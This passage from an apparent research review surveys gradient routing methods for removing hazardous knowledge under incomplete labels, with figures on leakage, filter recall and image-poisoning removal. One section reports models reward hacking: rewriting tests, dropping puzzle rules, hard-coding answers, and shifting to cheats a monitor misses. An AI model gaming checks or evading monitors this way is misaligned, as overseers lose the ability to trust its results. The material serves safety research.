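A difference in forget loss doesn't show how much an ablated model learned from the missed data. Shilov and colleagues therefore convert the loss into a number of tokens. They train ordinary models on all the retain data plus increasing amounts of forget data and record the forget loss of each. For an SGTM model, they then look up how much forget data would give an ordinary model the same loss, interpolating between the two nearest measurements. Leakage is this amount divided by the amount of forget data that the labels missed:

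$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{forget tokens that would give an ordinary model the same forget loss}}{\text{undiscovered forget tokens}}$$

A leakage of 1 means the general parameters learned as much from the undiscovered data as an ordinary model would. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on everything the filter missed.

In the team's example, the labels miss 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens. After ablation, the SGTM model's Spanish is about as good as that of an ordinary model that read all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage is

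$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

so the ablated model got less than 1% of the benefit that an ordinary model would have got from this text. The same 965,000 tokens are about 0.13% of all the Spanish. A filter would therefore have to catch about 99.87% of the Spanish to do as well as SGTM did with a labeler that caught 80%.

For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. If 40% was unlabeled and leakage was 0.02, the 287 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish would have taught the model as much as 5.7 million tokens would teach an ordinary model.

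These figures may be too favorable. In its other bilingual comparisons, the team calibrated the losses to correct for words that ablation had made extremely improbable. It didn't do so here because it wanted to keep the comparison between model sizes simple. If ablation suppressed some Spanish words in this way, the forget loss is too high and the leakage looks too low. SGTM models are also somewhat weaker in general, which has the same effect. Leakage also measures only how well the ablated model predicts Spanish without further training. An attacker might recover more by fine-tuning, but the team ran its relearning test only on the Wikipedia models.

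### Leakage in larger models

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in models of four sizes. Larger models trained on more text, and the reserved part of each block stayed at 64 neurons and one attention head, so it became a smaller share of the MLP:

| Parameters | Training steps | MLP neurons per block | Share of neurons reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 3,989 | 512 | 12.5% |
| 18 million | 9,204 | 1,024 | 6.3% |
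| 34 million | 17,484 | 1,536 | 4.2% |
| 64 million | 33,120 | 2,048 | 3.1% |

Leakage was lower in the larger models at every undiscovered share tested. The paper contrasts this with research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious documents in the training text. According to that research, the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behavior stays roughly constant as models and training sets grow.

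If missed hazardous text works the same way, filters have to become more accurate as training sets grow. Suppose that 1,000 missed documents are enough to teach a model a dangerous skill. The filter then has to miss fewer than 1 in 100 hazardous documents if the training set contains 100,000 of them, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 if it contains 10 million.

The contrast is less clear than it looks, because the poisoning result is about a number of documents and leakage is a ratio. The largest model trained on about eight times as many stories as the smallest, so with the same share of Spanish undiscovered, it also trained on about eight times as much unlabeled Spanish. The absolute amount of leaked Spanish would be lower for the largest model only if its leakage were less than about an eighth of the smallest model's. Larger models also tend to learn more from the same amount of text, so they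 could learn more Spanish even if the leaked amount stayed constant.

It is also unclear whether models learn hazardous knowledge the way they learn behavior from poisoned data. An attacker can write every planted document to teach the same behavior, but each virology paper contains different facts. A model might learn the field's general vocabulary from a few missed papers and still lack most of the details.

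### Half the labels in a 400-million-parameter model

In the largest of these tests, Roland and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models on their mixture of general text, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, with the labels removed from a random half of it. Filtering and LoRA treated all unlabeled text as general text. GRAM instead ran and updated the whole network, including all four modules, on every unlabeled batch.

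GRAM needed a design change to work well here. The team reduced each module from about 10% of the size of an ordinary MLP to 1.25%, and the general MLP to 95%. They don't give a reason, but half the general text now ran through all four modules, so large modules would probably have learned a lot of general knowledge, which ablation would then have removed.

With all its modules off, the GRAM model had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the four removed domains, while the filtered and LoRA models both had 0.85. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. The filtered model's ratio of 0.85 is high because filtering achieves little when it removes only half of a subject. The model still learns most of what it would have learned from the whole subject by training on the other half.

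GRAM's result is more surprising because its general parameters learned from roughly three quarters of the domain text, while the filtered model learned from only half. The general parameters learned from all the unlabeled domain text and, because $p_{as}$ was 0.5, from about half of the labeled domain text. The GRAM model still predicted this text much worse after ablation, so the general parameters must have learned less from each example or learned it in a form that needs the modules.

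Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but say they haven't tested this directly. The general parameters may also have come to depend on the modules, since each domain's module was on whenever GRAM trained on that domain. The ratio of 0.60 was measured directly after ablation, before any relearning, so it is consistent with both explanations.

The team also tested only the version with all modules off, so the result doesn't show whether a developer could still switch the subjects on one at a time. They might not be able to, because an unlabeled virology paper trains the cybersecurity module as well as the virology module.

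### Redirecting bad data after training

Gradient routing usually needs labels before training starts. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) instead start with a finished model whose developer later finds that some of its training data was wrong. Their models classify images, and the data to be forgotten consists of corrupted examples, such as pictures of cats labelled "dog". The aim is for the model to classify such images correctly.

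They sort the corruption by regularity, or how much the corrupted examples have in common. Random wrong labels have low regularity because no pattern connects them. Swapping the labels of some images between two classes has intermediate regularity. A poisoning attack has high regularity because every poisoned image contains the same small mark and has the same wrong label.

How badly filtering fails depends on whether the missed examples share a pattern. When a developer removes the corrupted images found so far and retrains the model, the others remain in the training set. If their labels are wrong at random, the damage is mostly limited to those images, but if they carry a poison mark, a few are enough to teach the model to misclassify any image with the mark. Hazardous knowledge probably includes both patterns and isolated facts, since the methods and concepts of virology recur in many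 papers while a particular measurement may appear in only one.

REM has four steps:

1. It adds new neurons with random weights to the finished network.
2. It applies the unlearning method NPO to the original network, using only the known corrupted examples, until the network no longer reproduces most of their wrong labels. This also damages its general accuracy.
3. It trains on all the data again to repair the damage. Every image uses the whole original network and a fixed 20% of the new neurons. This 20% is random for most images, but all the known corrupted images share the same one. NPO continues on the original network during this step.
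4. It deletes the new neurons.

The shared set of neurons is meant to store the corruption. Giving each example its own random set of neurons, as in the memorization sinks described earlier, can catch random wrong labels, but a regular pattern ends up in the neurons that all examples share. NPO has to come first because a trained network would otherwise keep using the neurons that already store the corruption. This may be relevant to the failed attempts to apply ERA to finished models.

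Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 training images and gave the methods ten different fractions of them, from 10% to 100%. The table shows averages over these ten fractions and the three kinds of corruption for a small image classifier. The last column is the product of the two accuracies, so a method can't score well by sacrificing one for the other.

| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy on clean test images | Product |
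|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7% |
| Retraining without the known corrupted images | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5% |
| NPO alone | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4% |

A transformer trained on photographs of house numbers gave a similar result, with a product of 73.3% for REM and 56.4% for retraining.

When half the poisoned images were known, the original network at first gave the wrong label to 99% of the poisoned images. During the procedure this fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, while the network with its new neurons switched on still reproduced the wrong labels. The corruption had therefore moved into the new neurons, even for poisoned images that had not been identified.

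Redirection accounts for only part of REM's average advantage. When Schoepf and colleagues kept NPO running but repaired the network with ordinary training on the data without the known corrupted images, the product was still 69.8%. The standard errors of the two results are 1.4 and 1.9 points, so the gain from redirection is fairly small compared with the uncertainty.

REM also did worse in a network with twice the capacity, where the product fell to 59.7%. The team attributes this to the larger network memorizing more of the individual wrong labels. The trend in the bilingual models was the opposite, but the larger bilingual models also trained on more text, while the image classifiers trained on the same images at both sizes.

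Schoepf and colleagues did not test REM on language models, though they expect it to work there, and they measured correct classification rather than resistance to relearning. In another experiment, they knew every corrupted image and applied the shared-neuron idea from the start of training, which captured the poison pattern. They suggest that leaving known bad examples in the training data could help catch unknown ones of the same kind. Gradient routing is based on the same reasoning.

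### When routing is worth its cost

When labels are accurate, filtering is hard to improve on. It leaves the training code unchanged, has no masks to tune and needs no reserved parameters. When every forest story had a label, the filtered model resisted relearning better than the ERA model. GRAM, also with complete labels, removed knowledge and resisted relearning about as well as filtering. SGTM did better than filtering on biology in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, but that experiment used a real classifier that made mistakes.

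When labels are missing, routing removes more of the targeted knowledge, but it also weakens the abilities the model is meant to keep. In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM's penalty on general knowledge was equivalent to losing roughly 5% of the training computation. A developer could instead use that computation to improve the labels. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a forward pass alone takes about two, so 5% of the training computation is enough to run a classifier with 15% as many parameters as the model over the entire training set. Developers usually run far smaller classifiers on pretraining data.

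Better labels still have limits, because hazardous passages often occur inside otherwise harmless documents and some documents have no clearly correct label. A developer can also use the better classifier for routing, where its remaining mistakes do less harm.

Gradient routing also requires the hazardous text to be in the training set, because the reserved parameters have to learn from it. Until ablation, the model contains at least some of the dangerous knowledge, so the developer has to protect its weights from theft. Filtering avoids this risk for a developer who only wants a safe public model, but one who wants to serve trusted virologists needs a model with the knowledge anyway.

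The choice between filtering and gradient routing depends mainly on how much a large model can learn from the few documents that a good filter misses. If it learns little, filtering is the better choice because it is simpler. If a few hundred papers can teach a model something dangerous, filtering needs higher recall than cheap labelers achieve, and routing may be worth a few percent more compute. The experiments with missing labels don't settle this, because the largest language model in them had 400 million parameters and nobody tested whether it could do anything dangerous.

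## Labels that miss a whole kind of content

Absorption is easiest when labeling errors are random, but real labelers make systematic errors. For example, a labeler that searches for a list of virus names will miss every lab manual that never names a virus, so the reserved parameters may not train on any labeled example of that kind.

### The errors of a real biology filter

To build their biology filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers related to biological threats. They kept the 6,178 terms for which at least 40% of the occurrences in their collection of biology papers were in threat-related papers. The strong filter described earlier discarded every document with two or more of these terms. A gentler version sent these documents to a small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents, and discarded only those that the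 classifier also flagged.

Shilov and colleagues attribute 44% precision at 98% recall to the classifier, but O'Brien and colleagues report those figures for the blocklist.

Neither figure measures the filter's performance on the web. About 36% of the evaluation documents were hazardous, so flagging everything would have given a precision of 36%. Many of the harmless ones were hard cases, such as biology papers and web pages that the blocklist had flagged. On pretraining data, the blocklist lets most documents through, but most of those it flags are probably harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier confirmed only about one in nine of the flagged documents as hazardous, or 0.94% of all pretraining documents.

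The classifier seems to have been right about most of the documents it cleared, even at the much stricter threshold the team normally used. On two tests of threat-related knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model averaged 39.7%. The model trained without any suspicious documents scored 29.9%, and the one that kept the documents the classifier had cleared scored 30.5%.

A more serious flaw in the 98% recall is that it doesn't count misses among hazardous web pages with fewer than two blocklist terms. The hazardous documents in the evaluation were scientific papers, rewritten versions of such papers, and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged for containing at least two of its terms.

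O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their expert-labeled documents are scientific papers, although lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions may contain the same knowledge. They therefore had a small language model rewrite papers in these three forms and trained the classifier on the results. This should help the classifier recognize less formal text, but it only checks documents that the blocklist flags. The other 91.58% of the pretraining documents went into training without further review.

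Running the classifier on the whole pretraining set would remove this blind spot. Classifying the suspicious documents took about 0.2% of the computation used for training, so classifying everything might take around 2.6%, if the other documents are about as long. The classifier would still have other blind spots, since it learned from papers, rewritten papers and pages that the blocklist had selected.

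Hazardous passages can also appear in long, otherwise harmless documents. The classifier splits long documents into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. This catches more embedded passages, but it also puts the harmless text around them into the forget data.

The harmless documents that a labeler flags also follow a pattern. The blocklist includes "Taq DNA polymerase" (a standard laboratory enzyme), "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells) and "complement activation" (part of the immune response), so it is much more likely to flag text on immunology, cancer research and ordinary lab work than text on history. Cloud and colleagues mention a similar problem with automated filters for toxic language, which can exclude valuable text from marginalized groups.

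Harmless text mislabeled as forget data may do more damage under gradient routing when the errors are concentrated in certain subjects than when they are random. If the forget data contains many harmless immunology papers, the reserved parameters will learn features for immunology. Unlabeled immunology papers may then train those parameters too, because absorption can occur with harmless text as well as hazardous text. This may explain part of the higher loss on medicine and chemistry in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model.

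### Overlap between labeled and missed text

Unlabeled data follows labeled data into the reserved parameters only to the extent that both use the same features. Adding one number to the earlier toy model shows this. As before, $r$ is what the general parameters contribute to a prediction, and the target is 1. The new number, $c$, is the overlap between the labeled kind of document and the missed kind, meaning the share of the target that the reserved parameters already supply on a missed document after learning the labeled kind perfectly.

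Suppose that all the labeled documents come first, which is the best order for absorption. On a missed document, the reserved parameters then contribute $c$, and a gap of $1-c$ remains. Both parts learn equally from this gap, so the general part ends at

$$r = \frac{1-c}{2}$$

If there are ten general weights for every reserved one, the general weights close ten elevenths of the gap instead of half. The table shows what remains after ablation:

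| Overlap $c$ | Equal parts | Ten general weights per reserved weight | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 1 |

Routing removes nearly everything when overlap is high. When overlap is low and the proportions are realistic, it does little better than filtering and still weakens the rest of the model.

Suppose a labeler catches research papers on influenza but misses lecture notes that cover the same research in plainer words. The overlap is probably high, because the notes discuss the same proteins and mutations. Neurons that learned from the papers how these proteins and mutations are related should therefore respond to the notes and predict much of their text.

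Computer security is a likely case of low overlap. Suppose the labeler catches security papers but misses working attack code in software repositories. The papers are English prose, while the code consists of function calls and syntax. The general parameters have learned to predict such code from many harmless programs, so the reserved neurons have little to add. The general parameters would then learn most of what is new in the attack code.

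A blind spot can also put harmful text into the labeled retain data, on which SGTM switches off the reserved parameters. This data is meant to be the text that a classifier scores as most clearly harmless, but a classifier that never learned to recognize attack code might well give it one of the lowest harm scores. The reserved parameters then couldn't absorb what the model learns from that code. Choosing the retain data partly at random, as in the Wikipedia experiment, would limit this damage.

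### An agent that knows which outcomes get labels

Randomly missing labels can still produce a pattern if the learner's input shows which labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues built this problem into their experiment in which an agent should walk to a diamond and not to a ghost. In each episode, each of the two squares is independently visible to the trainers with probability $p$, and the agent's input shows which squares are visible. With $p$ at 10%, both squares are hidden in 81% of episodes.

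The trainers can't express what they want as a reward, because the reward can't depend on something they don't observe. The agent trained on reward alone therefore misbehaved almost only where labels couldn't record it, by walking to hidden ghosts that were closer than the diamond.

The filtered agent, the other practical baseline, failed to learn the shortest path to the diamond whenever $p$ was below 40%. Both baselines scored better at high $p$, but Cloud and colleagues attribute much of this to the test episodes, where more squares were also visible.

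The agents scored 1 for a diamond and −1 for a ghost, with a discount for longer walks. The routed agent beat both baselines at 1% and 5%. At 10%, even the filtered agent that trained on a random sample of episodes with every outcome visible needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent. It eventually overtook the routed agent, whose score stayed about 0.2 lower because it still walked across ghosts that lay on the shortest path to the diamond.

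Routing avoided the baseline's problem because the label never changed the reward. The routed agent received the same reward for reaching a ghost as for reaching a diamond, and the label only determined which expert learned from the episode. Training therefore did not teach the agent to avoid visible ghosts, so it kept producing labeled examples of walking to a ghost throughout training.

Those labeled walks were also nearly the same as the unlabeled ones, because walking to a hidden ghost takes the same skills as walking to a visible one. The experiment is good evidence that routing doesn't teach a model to misbehave where labels are missing, but much weaker evidence that routing works when the unlabeled data is of a different kind from the labeled data.

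### Monitors with blind spots

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case on language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Their monitor, a simple program, flags cheating in the model's answers but always misses certain forms of it.

Their method adds two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to every MLP of a pretrained model whose own weights stay frozen. One adapter holds the reserved parameters and the other holds the trainable general parameters. Answers that the monitor flags train only the reserved adapter, with its gradient doubled to keep the total training signal about the same. All other answers train both adapters. The method also trains the general adapter alone some of the time, so that it still works when the team deletes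 the reserved one after training.

In the largest reinforcement learning experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by filling in a solution file and returning it with a test file. It earned the reward if the solution passed the returned test. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number must appear exactly once, or changing the puzzle to an easier one. The monitor caught every replaced test but missed the other two kinds of cheating.

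| Training | Answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged answers | about 26% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | about 22% |
| Gradient routing, reserved adapter deleted | 1.6% |

The model trained with a penalty stopped replacing tests and instead learned to remove the rule about the numbers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

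The routed model did far better, but the cheats the labels missed hardly appeared in its training. Before ablation, it replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers, while the other cheats stayed at about their starting rates. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already earning its reward through one cheat gains little from finding another. If so, there was almost no unlabeled cheating for the reserved adapter to absorb.

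The smaller experiments are more informative about absorption. The team trained a 135-million-parameter model on six simple tasks, and in some of them the model kept using cheats that the monitor missed throughout training. In one task, the model names the color of an object and earns extra reward for adding any of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor catches all of these except "indeed". When flagged answers were penalized, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. Filtering out flagged answers also led to high rates of undetected cheating across the tasks. Gradient routing left less cheating than any other method the team tested.

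These tasks favored routing, because the team had adjusted them until ordinary training produced a lot of detectable cheating. In three of them, the team also swapped the detected and missed forms. Routing still worked in two, which Ward and colleagues attribute to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the cheats. In the third, an addition task with the same four bonus words, the model cheated about 60% of the time after ablation. All the cheats in that task are extra words in an answer, so they should have a lot in common, but similarity between the detected and missed forms is evidently not enough if the detected ones are too rare.

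The team then had the monitor also miss a random half, three quarters or nine tenths of the detectable cheats. Routing left less cheating than the penalty did at every miss rate, and often far less, even when the monitor caught only one detectable cheat in ten. But the routed models were often worse at the intended task.

Another coding test shows that the reserved adapter had learned something broader than replacing tests. The team gave the 8-billion-parameter model, without further training, programming problems in almost the same file format. With the reserved adapter in place, the model cheated on 39.6% of them, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly did this by writing the expected answers directly into its solution, which it could not have practiced on the puzzles. Deleting the adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%.

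This generalization to new ways of cheating was closely tied to the format. In four of five variants that looked less like the training task, the model with both adapters cheated about as often as the starting model.

### Is it absorption?

Ward and colleagues divide the absorption hypothesis into two mechanisms. In the first, the reserved adapter may already make a cheat that the labels missed likely, which leaves a smaller error and so a smaller update for every parameter. In the second, the update may be as large as ever but go mostly to the reserved adapter, because that adapter already has relevant features. Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies mainly on the first mechanism, while the gradient measurements of Shilov and colleagues concern the second.

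They call their evidence for the second mechanism weak. In exploratory measurements on the small tasks, gradient size did not clearly separate the two adapters, although it had in the bilingual model.

The team chose extra neurons after first trying LoRA adapters, which separated the behaviors less well, and this choice does fit the earlier toy models. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix add their corrections together. If each correction could be any matrix, an unflagged answer would produce the same gradient for both, however much the reserved one had already learned. The same happens in the toy model with single weights, where both parts learn equally from unlabeled data. Extra neurons have their own input and output weights, so a neuron that already responds to cheating can learn more from a new example of it.

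The paper also includes a supervised experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest published use of gradient routing. The training examples showed an AI agent working on coding tasks, and half of them contained cheating. The team labeled a random 20% of the cheating examples, so the experiment doesn't test labels that miss a whole kind of cheating. On 99 new tasks with a prompt that asked for cheating, the routed model never cheated, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. The training examples were fixed in advance, so the lack of new cheats to discover can't explain this result. The team ran the experiment only once, and without the prompt the differences between methods were unclear.

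### From behavior to factual knowledge

These results are weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge than about behavior. A model in reinforcement learning produces its own training data, so a detected cheat can keep undetected ones from ever appearing. Pretraining text is fixed, so a virology lecture that the labels miss stays in the training set no matter what the reserved parameters have learned.

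The models of Ward and colleagues could also cheat before the adapters were added, and removing the reserved adapter returned their rate of cheating to roughly its starting level or below. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, the processing a model needs to do something, from a disposition, the processing that determines whether the model does it. They speculate that dispositions are easier to confine to one part of a network, because good and bad capabilities often share most of their skills, as a security researcher and a hacker do. Their gridworld agent needs the same path-finding for both goals. Virology is a capability, so success at removing cheating doesn't show that removing virology will work.

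Facts also have less in common with each other than forms of cheating do. A general tendency to cheat can produce cheats the model has never practiced, but a model can't work out an unrelated measurement of one virus from a hundred facts about another. In the toy model, the vocabulary of a missed lecture would overlap heavily with the labeled papers, while its isolated facts would have an overlap near zero. Ablation might therefore make a model much worse at predicting virology text but leave some facts found only in the missed documents. This might not be visible in an average loss over many tokens.

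Two experiments did use knowledge labels with systematic gaps. Routing only 20 virology words raised the loss on the rest of the biology text. In the Wikipedia experiment, the topic labels missed the biology in medical and chemical articles, and SGTM still removed more biology than the filter with the same gap. But the same classifier had labeled the biology test articles, so the result doesn't show whether the model forgot biology that it had read only in the missed articles.

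Roland and colleagues removed half of their labels at random. In their summary of the work, they list label errors that "aren't random and independent from the data" as an open question. A direct test would be to label only the research papers on a subject, leave lecture notes and news reports on it unlabeled, and then ask the ablated model about facts that appear only in the unlabeled documents.

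Until someone runs such a test, the toy model results suggest labeling at least some documents of every kind, even if that means catching fewer of the most obvious kind. A developer could do this with little effort by rewriting known hazardous papers as lectures, articles and exam questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and adding them to the labeled forget data. The reserved parameters would then also learn to respond to hazardous knowledge in those forms.
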